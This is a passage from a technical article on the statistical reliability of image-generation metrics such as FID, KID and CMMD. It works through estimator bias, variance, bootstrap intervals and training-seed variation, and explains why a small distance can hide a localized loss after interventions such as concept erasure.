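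*ScaleErasure* (2026) uses 500 images to choose its settings and 10,000 for its main results. Choosing settings by the lowest FID on a small sample may favour those that reduce diversity, because lower diversity also reduces FID's bias. The researchers therefore recomputed the tuning results with 10,000 images and found the same trends. For one setting, FID fell steadily from 4.56 to 2.60, and a modest difference in bias would not reverse that trend. For the other, the last four values lay between 3.14 and 3.15, which is too close to rank them.

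Small samples are less of a problem for scores without this bias. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* uses only 25 images per concept to check related concepts, but its metric, CMMD, has an unbiased estimator, as *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, 2024) points out. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) generated 500 images for each of 25 concepts and measured the share a classifier recognised. This share is an average, so a small sample makes it noisier but doesn't bias it.

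### Checks that expose a difference in bias

Equal sample sizes are still necessary, but not sufficient. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) evaluates generated medical images separately for combinations of demographic groups, the rarest of which have fewer than 100 images. With the model and data held fixed, cutting the sample from 600 images to 50 raised FID by a median of 29%, while KID stayed the same. A rare group's images would therefore look worse by FID simply because there are fewer of them.

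An evaluator can then extrapolate both scores and compare the corrected values. In the isotropic example, two-size extrapolation from 50,000 images gives an average rise of 0.83, close to the true 0.82. From 10,000 images it gives a rise of about 1.2, which is too large but has the right sign. The method also ranks the two models correctly in the 2,048-feature case of Bińkowski and colleagues. Doubling each model's score at 100,000 samples and subtracting its score at 50,000 gives 1122.3 and 1116.6, close to the true 1123.0 and 1114.8. Extrapolation cannot correct an evaluation with 480 images, since Chong and Forsyth use at least 5,000 images in every subset.

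Plotting both models' scores against 1/n shows whether a correction matters. Extrapolation already requires scores at several sample sizes, so the plot takes little extra work. If the two lines are parallel, the bias cancels and the gap between them is the true change. If they converge or cross, the sign or size of the measured change depends on n. In the isotropic example, an evaluator with 50,000 images from each model would find that the altered model scores better at 10,000 images but worse at 50,000.

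Another check is to score the original model against itself, using a second batch of images generated with new random seeds. When photographs are the reference set, the difference between the two batches' scores shows how much FID varies by chance. It does not reveal a difference in bias, because both batches come from the same model and have the same K.

When the original model's images are the reference set, the FID between the two batches is the score an unchanged model would get. The altered model needs fresh seeds too. If it reuses the reference images' seeds, its images share some of their sampling error with the reference images, and the baseline will be too high for a fair comparison.

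In the isotropic example with 10,000 images per batch, the original model scores about 210 against itself, and the altered model scores about 207 against the original. No model can truly be closer to the original than the original itself, so a score reliably below this baseline suggests that the two models have different biases.

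## KID removes the bias but not the noise

An evaluator can avoid FID's bias by using KID, which has an unbiased estimator at every sample size. A single estimate can still be far from the true value, and some changes to a model barely affect KID.

### The formula

KID is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, used to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. MMD requires a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two embeddings are. Let x and x′ be independent images from the model, and y and y′ independent images from the reference. Then

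MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over all possible draws. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. If images resemble others from their own distribution more than those from the other one, it is positive.

KID is the squared MMD between Inception embeddings with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

Here x·y is the sum of the products of matching features, and d is the number of features. With a single feature the kernel expands to 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³, and the squared MMD becomes

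3·(gap in E[x])² + 3·(gap in E[x²])² + (gap in E[x³])²

KID therefore depends on the mean, the spread and the skewness of the embeddings. Two distributions that match in all three have a KID of zero even if they differ in other ways.

### Why an unbiased estimate can be negative

The obvious way to estimate the average similarity within a set of n images is to average over all n² pairs. But n of those pairs match an image with itself, and on average an image is more similar to itself than to other images. These self-pairs make the estimate too high. The unbiased estimator leaves them out:

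KID estimate = Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) − 2·Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/n²

Every remaining pair consists of two independent images, as in the definition, so each of the three averages is correct in expectation.

For an example small enough to compute by hand, suppose a single feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, for both the model and the reference. The true distance is 0. The kernel gives k(0, 0) = k(0, 1) = 1 and k(1, 1) = 8. An evaluator draws two images from each distribution and happens to get one 0 and one 1 both times:

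- within the model's sample, the only pair is 0 and 1, with similarity 1;
- within the reference sample, the similarity is also 1;
- across the samples, the four similarities are 1, 1, 1 and 8, with an average of 2.75.

The estimate is 1 + 1 − 2 × 2.75 = −3.5, although the samples are identical and a squared distance cannot be negative. Over all possible draws, the estimate is −3.5 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 5/8 and +7 with probability 1/8, which averages to 0. Including the self-pairs would prevent negative values but raise the average to 1.75.

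Negative KID estimates are common when two distributions are close. In *What FID Hides*, Hao Chen (2026) compared two independent batches from the same face generator, StyleGAN2-ADA. The KID estimate was −0.000044 with 2,500 images per batch, while FID was 5.97 with 5,000. Evaluators should report negative KID values unchanged, because replacing them with zero brings the bias back. In the hand-computed example, doing so would raise the average from 0 to 0.875.

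### Two rates of error

For samples of equal size, *Fast Non-Parametric Tests of Relative Dependency and Similarity* (2016) gives the variance of the unbiased estimate as

variance = 4(n − 2)/(n(n − 1))·ζ₁ + 2/(n(n − 1))·ζ₂

ζ₁ comes from differences between individual images. Take any image and subtract its average similarity to the reference from its average similarity to the model's images. ζ₁ is positive if this difference varies from image to image. When the two distributions are the same, the difference is zero for every image, so ζ₁ is zero and only the second term remains. The standard error is then proportional to 1/n. When the distributions differ, the first term usually dominates in large samples, and the standard error is proportional to 1/√n.

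*Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) confirmed both rates in simulations with between 100 and 10,000 draws from one-dimensional Gaussians. "Usually" is needed because ζ₁ is also zero for some pairs of different distributions, as *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) shows.

The feature that is 0 or 1 shows how far apart the two rates are:

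| Share of ones, model and reference | True value | Standard error, n = 100 | Standard error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With a hundred times as many images, the error falls by a factor of 100 in the first row and about 10 in the second. Even at the faster rate near zero, an evaluator needs about four times as many images to detect a gap half as large, because KID is a squared distance. If the shares differ by δ, the true value is 7δ², so halving δ divides it by four.

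### Confidence intervals near zero

The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Bińkowski and colleagues describe KID estimates as asymptotically normal, but the theorem in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) proves this for distributions that differ. The theorem therefore applies when comparing a model with photographs, since no current model matches them exactly. It may not apply when comparing an altered model with its original, because the true distance could be zero.

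In the example with equal shares, the estimate from a large sample behaves like 3.5·(Z² − 1)/n, where Z is a standard normal variable. About 68% of estimates are negative, but none is much below −3.5/n, while positive estimates can be several times larger in size. The middle 95% of estimates run from −3.5/n to +14.1/n, whereas a normal curve with the same standard error would give −9.7/n to +9.7/n. The skew shrinks when many features contribute about equally but persists if a few dominate.

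The standard error is also harder to estimate when the true KID is near zero. The ζ₂ term matters there, but a formula that keeps only the ζ₁ term gives a standard error of almost zero. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (2019) derives variance estimators that keep both terms, for a single squared MMD estimate and for the difference between two correlated ones. The second suits a before-and-after comparison in which both models' scores use the same photographs.

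To compare the two models directly, an evaluator can pool the images, shuffle the labels "original" and "altered" many times, and recompute KID after each shuffle. This shows how KID behaves when nothing has changed. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) instead uses cross-MMD, a version of MMD whose errors are approximately normal even when the distributions are equal. Both methods test only whether a difference is detectable, but equivalence tests can also be built on MMD.

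### The spread over subsets

The computation KID requires grows with the square of the sample size, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommend computing it on small subsets and averaging the results. For models that generate images of bedrooms and faces, they started with 25,000 generated images and 25,000 real ones. They drew 1,000 of each, computed KID, repeated this 100 times, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the 100 values. One bedroom model scored 0.028 with a standard deviation of 0.002.

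This 0.002 is the standard error of KID computed from 1,000 images. The average of 100 such values is more precise, but not ten times as precise, because the subsets overlap and all come from the same pool of 25,000 images. When the model clearly differs from the reference, KID computed from the whole pool has a standard error of 0.002/√25, or 0.0004, and averaging more subsets cannot bring the error below this. Using only 100 subsets adds a little more noise, so the bedroom model's standard error was about 0.00045, not the 0.0002 obtained by dividing 0.002 by √100.

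If the two distributions are equal, averaging KID over subsets wastes much of the sample. KID computed from all 25,000 images would have a standard error of 0.04σ, compared with about 0.11σ for the average over 100 subsets. An evaluator comparing an altered model directly with its original should therefore use all the images at once if possible. With 25,000 images per model, this means computing about two billion similarities, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

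The spread over subsets can also be too small. If each subset is 1,000 images drawn without replacement from a pool of only 1,000, every subset is the same and the reported standard deviation is zero.

### What software computes

MMD software does not always return the unbiased estimate. seqme, a library for evaluating generated sequences, offers both the biased and the unbiased estimate but defaults to the biased one, including for its version of KID. It returns a single number without an error bar. PyTorch's *maximum mean discrepancy* metric averages unbiased estimates over batches, sets the average to zero if it is negative, and takes the square root, so its result for two identical distributions is above zero on average. The documentation of MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, describes its unbiased MMD as non-negative, but the unbiased estimate can be negative, as Gretton and colleagues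 point out.

*Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025) reports cases in which the biased estimator detected differences better than the unbiased one. A test can still work with a biased estimator if its threshold is computed with the same estimator, because the threshold then includes the bias too. A published score has no such threshold, so readers need to know whether the evaluator used the biased or the unbiased estimator.

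### CMMD

CMMD replaces KID's embedding and kernel. Jayasumana defines it as the squared MMD between embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, computed with the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where σ = 10. Jayasumana multiplies the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

Part of the case for CMMD is an experiment in which KID was wrong for reasons unrelated to sample size. The researchers took Muse, an image generator that refines its pictures in steps, and stopped it early to lower their quality. Human raters compared pictures for 1,633 prompts and preferred the full model's 92.5% of the time. KID nevertheless improved from 0.0105 to 0.0080, so a developer who checked only KID would have reported a gain. FID improved too, but CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 0.951, in agreement with the raters.

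The paper states CMMD in its unbiased form, but a program that computes CMMD may use the biased one. seqme's Gaussian MMD, for example, cites the paper and copies its σ and scale, yet includes the self-pairs by default. For kernels of this type, *FastMMD* (2014) gives the exact gap between the two forms. With n images in each set and CMMD's scale, the biased form is higher by

1,000·(2 − S₁ − S₂)/(n − 1)

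where S₁ and S₂ are the average similarities within the two sets, self-pairs included. If both are 0.995, the gap is 0.002 at 5,000 images but 0.42 at 25, more than the difference between the two versions of Muse. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* uses CMMD at both of these sample sizes, so the choice of form could matter a great deal for its 25-image comparisons and hardly at all for its 5,000-caption one. A less diverse model has a higher average similarity and therefore a smaller bias, so the biased form can reward lost diversity in the same way as FID.

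### Why KID misses a loss of diversity

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Hao Chen measured it for KID and FID with pairs of Gaussian samples in which the second distribution was narrower than the first. Each test compared the observed score with scores from 99 random relabellings, with a 5% false alarm rate when nothing has changed. With 100 dimensions and 100 samples, KID's power stayed below 0.25 for every reduction in spread from 5% to 25%. For a 5% reduction, it was only 0.083 even with 1,000 samples, barely above the false alarm rate. FID's power was higher but reached only 0.75.

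The kernel explains this result. Let the original's embeddings have d uncorrelated Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the altered model's have standard deviation s. The means agree and the third moments are all zero, so only the second moments contribute:

KID = 3·(1 − s²)²/d

For d = 100 and s = 0.95, the true change in KID is 0.00029. When nothing has changed, the standard error of the estimate is about 8.5/(n√d), or 0.00085 for 1,000 samples. Almost all of this error comes from chance differences between the sample means, which the kernel weights heavily. The true change is about a third of the standard error, so a test should detect it about 9% of the time, close to the measured 8.3%. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 7,400 samples.

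Much smaller samples contain enough information to detect the change. In the same study, a test that uses a Gaussian kernel to compare similarity within one set with similarity within the other had a power of 0.993 with 100 samples. When one distribution is narrower, its members are more alike and the other's are less alike. MMD adds the average similarities within the two sets, so these changes largely cancel, whereas subtracting one average from the other preserves them.

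### The Monge Inception Distance

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, propose a metric that needs neither a covariance matrix nor a kernel. To compute the Monge Inception Distance, an evaluator:

1. picks a random direction and projects every embedding onto it, which leaves one number per image;
2. sorts the numbers in each set and pairs the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on;
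3. averages the squared gaps between the paired numbers;
4. repeats this for 100 to 1,000 directions, averages the results, and multiplies by 3d to bring the score to a scale similar to FID's.

They conclude that 5,000 samples can replace the 50,000 usual for FID. In their tests on small ImageNet pictures, the new metric separated generated from real images at 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. The new metric also correlated closely with 50,000-image FID over a training run. However, MMD did about as well as the new metric at ranking five training checkpoints, and matched it again at 5,000 samples in ranking degrees of blur and other distortions. These experiments support using the new metric to rank models that differ visibly, which is easier than showing that an altered model has hardly changed.

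The new metric is also biased upward, because it is a plug-in estimate of a squared distance. In the example with a 0-or-1 feature and two images per set, the squared gap averages 0.375 before scaling, even though the distributions are the same. Evaluators therefore need the same checks for it as for FID.

Hao Chen tested how well several metrics ranked the severity of eight kinds of change, with 200 samples per set. The average rank correlation with the true severity was 0.27 for FID, 0.38 for KID and 0.53 for the Monge Inception Distance. For at least one kind of change, the correlation was close to zero for KID and the Monge Inception Distance, and negative for FID.

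### Which claims KID can support

The bedroom model gives a rough guide to how large a rise in KID an evaluator can rule out when comparing generated images with photographs. Suppose its KID is about 0.028 both before and after an intervention. With 1,000 images per model, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of up to about 0.003, so the evaluator can rule out only a rise of more than about 0.006, a fifth of the score. With 25,000 images and 100 subsets, the limit is about 0.0013. Using the same photographs for both scores should lower both limits somewhat.

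The sample size needed for a direct comparison with the original model depends heavily on the kind of change. The table applies the formulas above to 2,048 uncorrelated features, for a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

| Change in the altered model | True FID from the original | Images needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts, spread unchanged | 0.82 | 400 |
| Spread falls by 10% | 20.5 | 8,500 |
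| Spread falls by 5% | 5.1 | 33,000 |
| Spread falls by 2% | 0.82 | 200,000 |

A few hundred images are enough to detect a small shift in the mean, but detecting a loss of diversity that produces the same FID takes about 500 times as many. A KID near zero at 10,000 images is therefore good evidence against a shift in the mean but weak evidence against a 5% loss of spread.

Real embeddings are correlated, and interventions that reduce diversity often move the mean as well, so KID can perform better than the table suggests. Hao Chen's study of StyleGAN2-ADA includes mild truncation, which trades diversity for more typical faces. Recall, which measures how much of the original's variety remains, fell from 0.750 to 0.698. KID rose to 0.00119 with only 2,500 images, far above the −0.000044 between two batches from the unaltered model.

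## Which sources of randomness an error bar covers

The standard errors for FID and KID describe how far a score would move if the evaluator drew new images from the same model. Other parts of an evaluation could also have come out differently:

- the noise seeds from which the model generates its images;
- the prompts;
- the reference images;
- the random choices in training or in the intervention, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples;
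- the judge or scoring rule, which may be a classifier, a person or a language model.

An error bar covers only the sources that the evaluator allowed to vary when computing it.

### Adding up the variance

Suppose a developer applies an intervention in R independent runs. An evaluator gives every resulting model the same P prompts, generates m images per prompt, has J judges score each image and averages the scores. If the sources act independently, then

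variance = V_run/R + V_prompt/P + V_judge/J + V_image/(R·P·m)

Each V is the variance that one source contributes. A score that compares the images with N photographs also has a term of roughly V_reference/N. Generating more images for the same prompts raises m, which shrinks only the V_image term.

Take the model that draws the requested object in 80% of its images, and suppose that it always succeeds on half of the possible prompts and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Then V_prompt is 0.04 and V_image is 0.12. With one run and an error-free judge, the standard errors are:

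| Prompts | Images per prompt | Total images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 points |

An evaluator who treated the 10,000 images from 100 prompts as independent would report a standard error of 0.4 points, a fifth of the correct value.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same division for language models. Rerunning a benchmark on the same questions shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how much the score depends on the choice of questions. Wang allows that this second source of variation is irrelevant if only those exact questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public. That exception usually doesn't apply to a preservation claim, which extends to untested prompts.

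The choice of judge can add more error to a benchmark score than all other sources of randomness combined. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored from 1 to 10, and had the same five models judge the answers. For the answers from one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance in scores was 1.53 between questions, 0.27 between answers to the same question and 0.95 between judges, with a residual of 1.49. With one answer per question and one judge picked at random, the standard error of the benchmark score is about 0.99. Ten answers per question would lower it only to 0.98, because more answers don't reduce the variance between judges.

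Using one judge for both the original and the altered model removes any leniency that applies equally to both, but not a preference for one model's style. Four of the five judges scored Gemini 3 Flash above GPT-5.2 by 0.11 to 0.19 points, but the fifth, GPT-5.2, scored itself higher by 0.47. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges across questions, which costs no more than using one.

Evaluators often ignore variation in the reference images when they compute error bars. *ORCA* (2026), a text-to-image paper, estimates the spread of FID by resampling the generated images while holding 30,000 COCO photographs fixed. This method is appropriate for a claim about the distance to those photographs. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) resamples both the real and the generated images, and notes that its intervals still don't cover the variation between training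 runs.

### How far retraining moves FID

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured how much FID varies between training runs, using several hundred SiT image generators trained on ImageNet. In the main experiment they trained 25 networks of one size with the same recipe, changing only the random seeds, and generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each. The 250 FID scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69 and averaged 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.137 (0.4% of the score) across image sets from one network and 0.438 (1.3%) across the averages of the 25 networks, so retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images.

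Given these figures, generating more images from the same network barely improves an estimate of how well the recipe performs. With one image set from one network, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.46. Ten sets from that network lower it to 0.44, while one set from each of ten networks lowers it to 0.14. Both options use 500,000 images, but the second requires ten times as much training.

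Dufour and colleagues varied one source of training randomness at a time to see how much each affected FID. The standard deviation of FID was 0.336 when they varied only the noise added to the images at each training step, 0.294 when they varied only the initial weights, and 0.221 when they varied only the order of the data. With about 25 networks per condition, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 14%, so the order of the first two is tentative. A control experiment fixed all three sources, leaving only the tiny rounding differences of parallel hardware. The trained weights still differed by about 5–6%, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047.

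Larger models and longer training did not remove the spread. Across four model sizes and training lengths from 200,000 to 2 million steps, it stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the score, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest model, the luckiest run needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. Guidance strength controls how closely images follow their class label, and tuning it separately for each combination of network and image set cut the spread to 0.67%.

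The paper advises readers to treat small gaps as inconclusive, but gives the threshold as about 1.3% in one place, 2% in another and 3–4% in a third. The 3–4% threshold is the right one for comparing two recipes with one training run each. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.8%. Two equally good recipes would then differ by more than 2% in over a quarter of comparisons, and by more than 3.6% in only 5%.

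Dufour and colleagues present the 1.3% only as a guide for SiT on ImageNet, and it also depends on the metric. With DINOv2 embeddings, retraining moved the distance 4.8 times as much as resampling did, but it moved recall only 0.28 times as much as resampling did.

The threshold also does not carry over directly to interventions, because the original and altered versions of a model share one training run, and much of that run's randomness affects both scores. For example, the nudity erasure on FLUX raised FID by 0.38, or 1.8% of the original score, which looks inconclusive if the threshold is applied anyway.

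### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a method

A checkpoint is one particular set of trained weights. Training randomness is irrelevant to a claim about a released checkpoint, since users will run those exact weights. A claim that a method preserves behaviour also covers the models that other developers will make with it, so the evidence has to include several independent training runs.

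*Learning When to Denoise* (2026) supports a checkpoint claim by comparing a new image generator with an earlier one, SFD-XL, using three fresh sets of 50,000 images from each. With guidance, the new checkpoint averaged 1.023 and the old one 1.056, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.010. The gap of 0.033 is nearly four times its standard error of 0.009, so the two checkpoints score differently at this sample size. Part of the gap could still be bias, which Chong and Forsyth showed differs between models.

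Whether the new method is better is less certain, and only retraining both models would settle it. The gap is 3.1% of the score. Two equally good methods could easily differ by that much if training runs vary by 1.3%, as in the unguided SiT networks. If runs vary by 0.67%, as with tuned guidance, the gap would be hard to explain by chance.

The two kinds of preservation claim can differ in the same way. Suppose a developer compresses a model's weights and decides in advance that a rise in FID of up to 0.3 is too small to matter. The average FID over ten image sets is 20.00 for the original model and 20.10 for the compressed one, with a standard deviation of 0.08 per set. The standard error of the change is 0.036, and the confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. The whole interval is below 0.3, so, leaving bias aside, the claim holds for this checkpoint.

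The developer then applies the same compression to five separately trained models, and FID changes by +0.10, +0.35, −0.05, +0.60 and +0.25. The average change is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.11. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors on either side instead of two, so it runs from −0.06 to 0.56. The data therefore do not support the claim that the method raises FID by less than 0.3 on average, regardless of how many images the developer used to measure each change.

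In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) recommend this paired design for interventions. They released 25 versions of the language model BERT, trained with different seeds, so that researchers could apply an intervention to each version and compare the result with the original. Their Multi-Bootstrap computes the uncertainty by repeatedly sampling both training seeds and test examples with replacement and averaging the change over each sample. Their proof covers scores that are averages over test examples, such as accuracy, so it does not cover FID.

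Repeating only the intervention from the same starting model can understate the spread in results. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) studied methods that make image classifiers forget some of their training data. The results depended more on the seed of the starting model than on the seed of the unlearning step. The intervention's seed can still matter when two methods are close. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of calibration seed can reverse the ranking of two quantization methods.

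Many concept-removal methods start from a public model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained only once. Repeating the erasure on that model can support a claim about how the method performs there, but a claim about other models requires testing the method on them too.

### Why a bootstrap interval for FID can miss

Evaluators often estimate the uncertainty of FID with the bootstrap, which needs no new images. They draw n images at random with replacement from the n already generated, so some appear several times and others not at all, and then compute FID on this sample. They repeat both steps many times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

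Bootstrap resampling gives FID scores that are too high, whereas for an average such as accuracy the resampled scores centre on the original score. If F is the true FID and K/n is the leading part of the bias, the score from n images averages F + K/n. Each resample is drawn from those n images, so it adds the same bias again, and the resampled scores average about F + 2K/n, which is also the average score of n/2 fresh images. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?*, halving the sample from 50,000 images raised FID by 0.66, so bootstrap intervals for the 50,000-image scores would be centred about 0.66 above the reported values, which are already biased upward.

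In *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026), the bootstrap interval excluded the score it was meant to describe for all six combinations of model and dataset. For example, the model for bedroom images scored 5.86 on 50,000 images, but its interval ran from 6.03 to 6.22. The paper attributes this to resampling, which leaves fewer distinct images.

A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63.2% of the original images when it is as large as the original pool. To compensate, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) draws 15,823 images, because 63.2% of 15,823 is about 10,000, the intended number of distinct images. But the share of distinct images falls when the resample is larger than the pool, and 15,823 draws from a pool of 10,000 contain only about 7,900 distinct images. With such a pool, the larger resample reduces the added bias by 37% but does not remove it, because repeated images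 still carry extra weight. It also makes the interval about 20% too narrow, since the spread is that of a sample of 15,823 images and the evaluator has only 10,000.

Resampling can also distort a before-and-after difference. *Q-Drift* (2026), which corrects errors in quantized image generators, resamples matching images from two versions together and computes an interval for the difference in FID. It warns that this pairing does not guarantee that the two versions' biases cancel. If the biases differ, the measured change already includes that difference, and the bootstrap adds it again. In the isotropic example with 10,000 images, the true change was +0.82, the measured change was −1.3, and a bootstrap interval would be centred near −3.4.

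When the original model's images are the reference set, the true distance may be zero. Resampled FIDs are practically always positive, so the ordinary interval would exclude zero even if the intervention had changed nothing. Rippl, Munk and Sturm (2015) derive separate error distributions for equal and for different Gaussians in *Limit laws of the empirical Wasserstein distance*, so a method that works for clearly different models need not work when the true distance is zero.

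### Better intervals

A simple way to correct the interval is to use the bootstrap's shift as an estimate of the bias. The bedroom model's resampled scores averaged 6.14, which is 0.28 above the original 5.86. The original score is probably too high by a similar amount, which puts the true FID near 5.58. Reflecting the interval around the original score corrects for this bias. The new lower limit is 2 × 5.86 − 6.22 = 5.50, and the new upper limit is 2 × 5.86 − 6.03 = 5.69. The table shows the same calculation for all three datasets.

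| Dataset | FID from all images | Ordinary interval | Reflected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 5.86 | 6.03 to 6.22 | 5.50 to 5.69 |
| Churches | 5.32 | 5.50 to 5.67 | 4.97 to 5.14 |
| Faces | 10.87 | 11.11 to 11.36 | 10.38 to 10.63 |

The limits are rough because the paper used only 50 resamples. The method relies on K/n being most of the bias. It suits samples much larger than the number of features, and it does not solve the problem that arises when the true distance is zero.

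*Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) avoids recomputing FID on resamples. Instead, it resamples and averages first-order influences, which measure how much FID would change if one image had slightly more weight. This resampling adds no bias because the influences enter only as an average. The interval is centred on the original score, so the original K/n bias remains.

An evaluator can remove that remaining bias by centring the interval on a corrected estimate, such as FID-infinity, and widening it slightly to account for the noise that extrapolation adds. Computing FID-infinity on each bootstrap resample would not remove the bias, because the resamples are drawn from the n original images and extrapolating from them gives the uncorrected score of those images.

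Generating several fresh image sets and computing a corrected score for each is the most direct method and requires the fewest assumptions. It can reveal more noise than expected. In *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching*, two sets of 50,000 images from one SiT setting scored 12.5 and 12.7, a gap of 0.2. Based on the 0.4% spread in the seed study, a typical gap would be about 0.07.

When an evaluator compares a model directly with the original, the true distance may be zero. *Inference for Empirical Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (2016) shows that in this case the ordinary bootstrap fails for a related family of distances, but resamples much smaller than the full sample work. Smaller resamples increase FID's bias, so an evaluator would also have to correct for that. It is simpler to compare the score with the distance between two fresh batches from the original model.

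## What a small distance leaves out

Even with enough images to eliminate bias and noise, a distance near zero between an altered model and its original would not prove that the intervention preserved the original's behaviour. FID and KID can be zero for two different distributions. An average over all prompts can hide a severe loss on a few of them, and a quality score can stay the same while the model stops refusing harmful requests.

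### Different distributions at distance zero

Suppose again that the embedding is a single number. The original model's outputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The altered model produces only the values −1 and +1, equally often. Its outputs also have mean 0 and variance 1, so FID is exactly 0. The average of x³ is 0 for both models, so KID, which depends only on the averages of x, x² and x³, is 0 as well. If the number measured brightness, every picture from the altered model would have one of two brightness levels. FID and KID would miss this however many images were used, but a histogram of the brightness of 20 images would show it.

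Hao Chen proves that every distribution with any variation has an FID of zero with some other distribution. If the first distribution is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, a many-dimensional version of the ±1 model is an example.

In the same study, Chen took 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to match the mean and covariance of the Inception embeddings of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. The KID estimates were both close to zero, at −0.000052 for the noise and 0.0000086 for the photographs. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the FIDs were 31.1 for noise and 76.0 for real images.

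The gap between 24.7 and 58.6 exaggerates the problem. The held-out photographs come from the same source as the reference set, so their true FID is 0, and their score of 58.6 is bias from using only 512 images with 2,048 features. The noise images avoided much of this bias because they were optimised to fit the same reference sample that was later used to score them.

Another of Chen's experiments is better evidence about exact distances. It drew samples from a two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 embeddings, without fitting the samples to the reference. With 2,000 samples, FID was 24.5 for the two-cluster distribution and 24.3 for real images. With 25,000, it was 2.00 and 1.99. The two scores remained nearly equal even though the bias had shrunk to less than a tenth of its earlier size.

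An intervention is unlikely to turn pictures into noise and still match the mean and covariance by accident. The risk is greater if developers train a model to lower its FID, because training then rewards matching those two quantities. FID and KID can also miss milder changes. Chen altered real embeddings in four ways that left the mean and covariance intact, for example by making the features more skewed, and compared mild with severe versions. FID scored the severe version worse in 45% to 55% of pairs, and KID in 48% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither metric detected a growing share of near-duplicates in a sample. In each of these tests Chen restored the mean and covariance afterwards, which a real intervention would not do, so the results don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

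A Gaussian kernel, such as the one in CMMD, removes this weakness because its population distance is zero only when the two embedding distributions are identical. But it cannot detect differences that the embedding network discards. If a distorted hand and a normal one have the same embedding, no distance between embeddings can distinguish them.

### How an average dilutes a loss

Suppose a model draws the requested object in 80% of its images for every kind of prompt. An intervention lowers this to 20% on 1% of the prompts and changes nothing else. Average accuracy falls by 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 percentage points, from 80% to 79.4%.

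A developer who had declared in advance that a one-point loss was too small to matter would accept this model, and would be right about the average. The model could fail on every affected prompt and still be accepted, because that would lower the average by only 0.8 points. A limit on the average loss therefore does not limit the loss on a small group of prompts.

The loss is also hard to detect with a finite sample. If each model generates 10,000 independent images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.57 points, nearly as large as the loss. Detecting the loss with 80% power would take about 70,000 images per model. If the evaluator knew which prompts to test, 100 images per model would be plenty, because the difference on those prompts would be 60 points, with a standard error of 5.7.

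FID dilutes a loss even more. Suppose the original's embeddings have variance 1 on every feature and the same distribution for all prompts. On 1% of prompts, the intervention shifts one feature by 5. For those prompts alone, the FID from the original is 5² = 25. For all prompts together:

- the mean of that feature moves by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025;
- its variance rises from 1 to 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 ≈ 1.25, so its standard deviation rises to about 1.117, which adds 0.117² ≈ 0.0137.

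The total is about 0.016. FID dilutes the loss by a factor of about 1,500, compared with 100 for accuracy, because FID squares changes that averaging has already made small.

### Damage near an erased concept

In concept removal, an evaluator has some idea where to look, since related concepts are the most likely to suffer. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench to test them. It covers more than 100 concepts with four kinds of relation:

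- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger;
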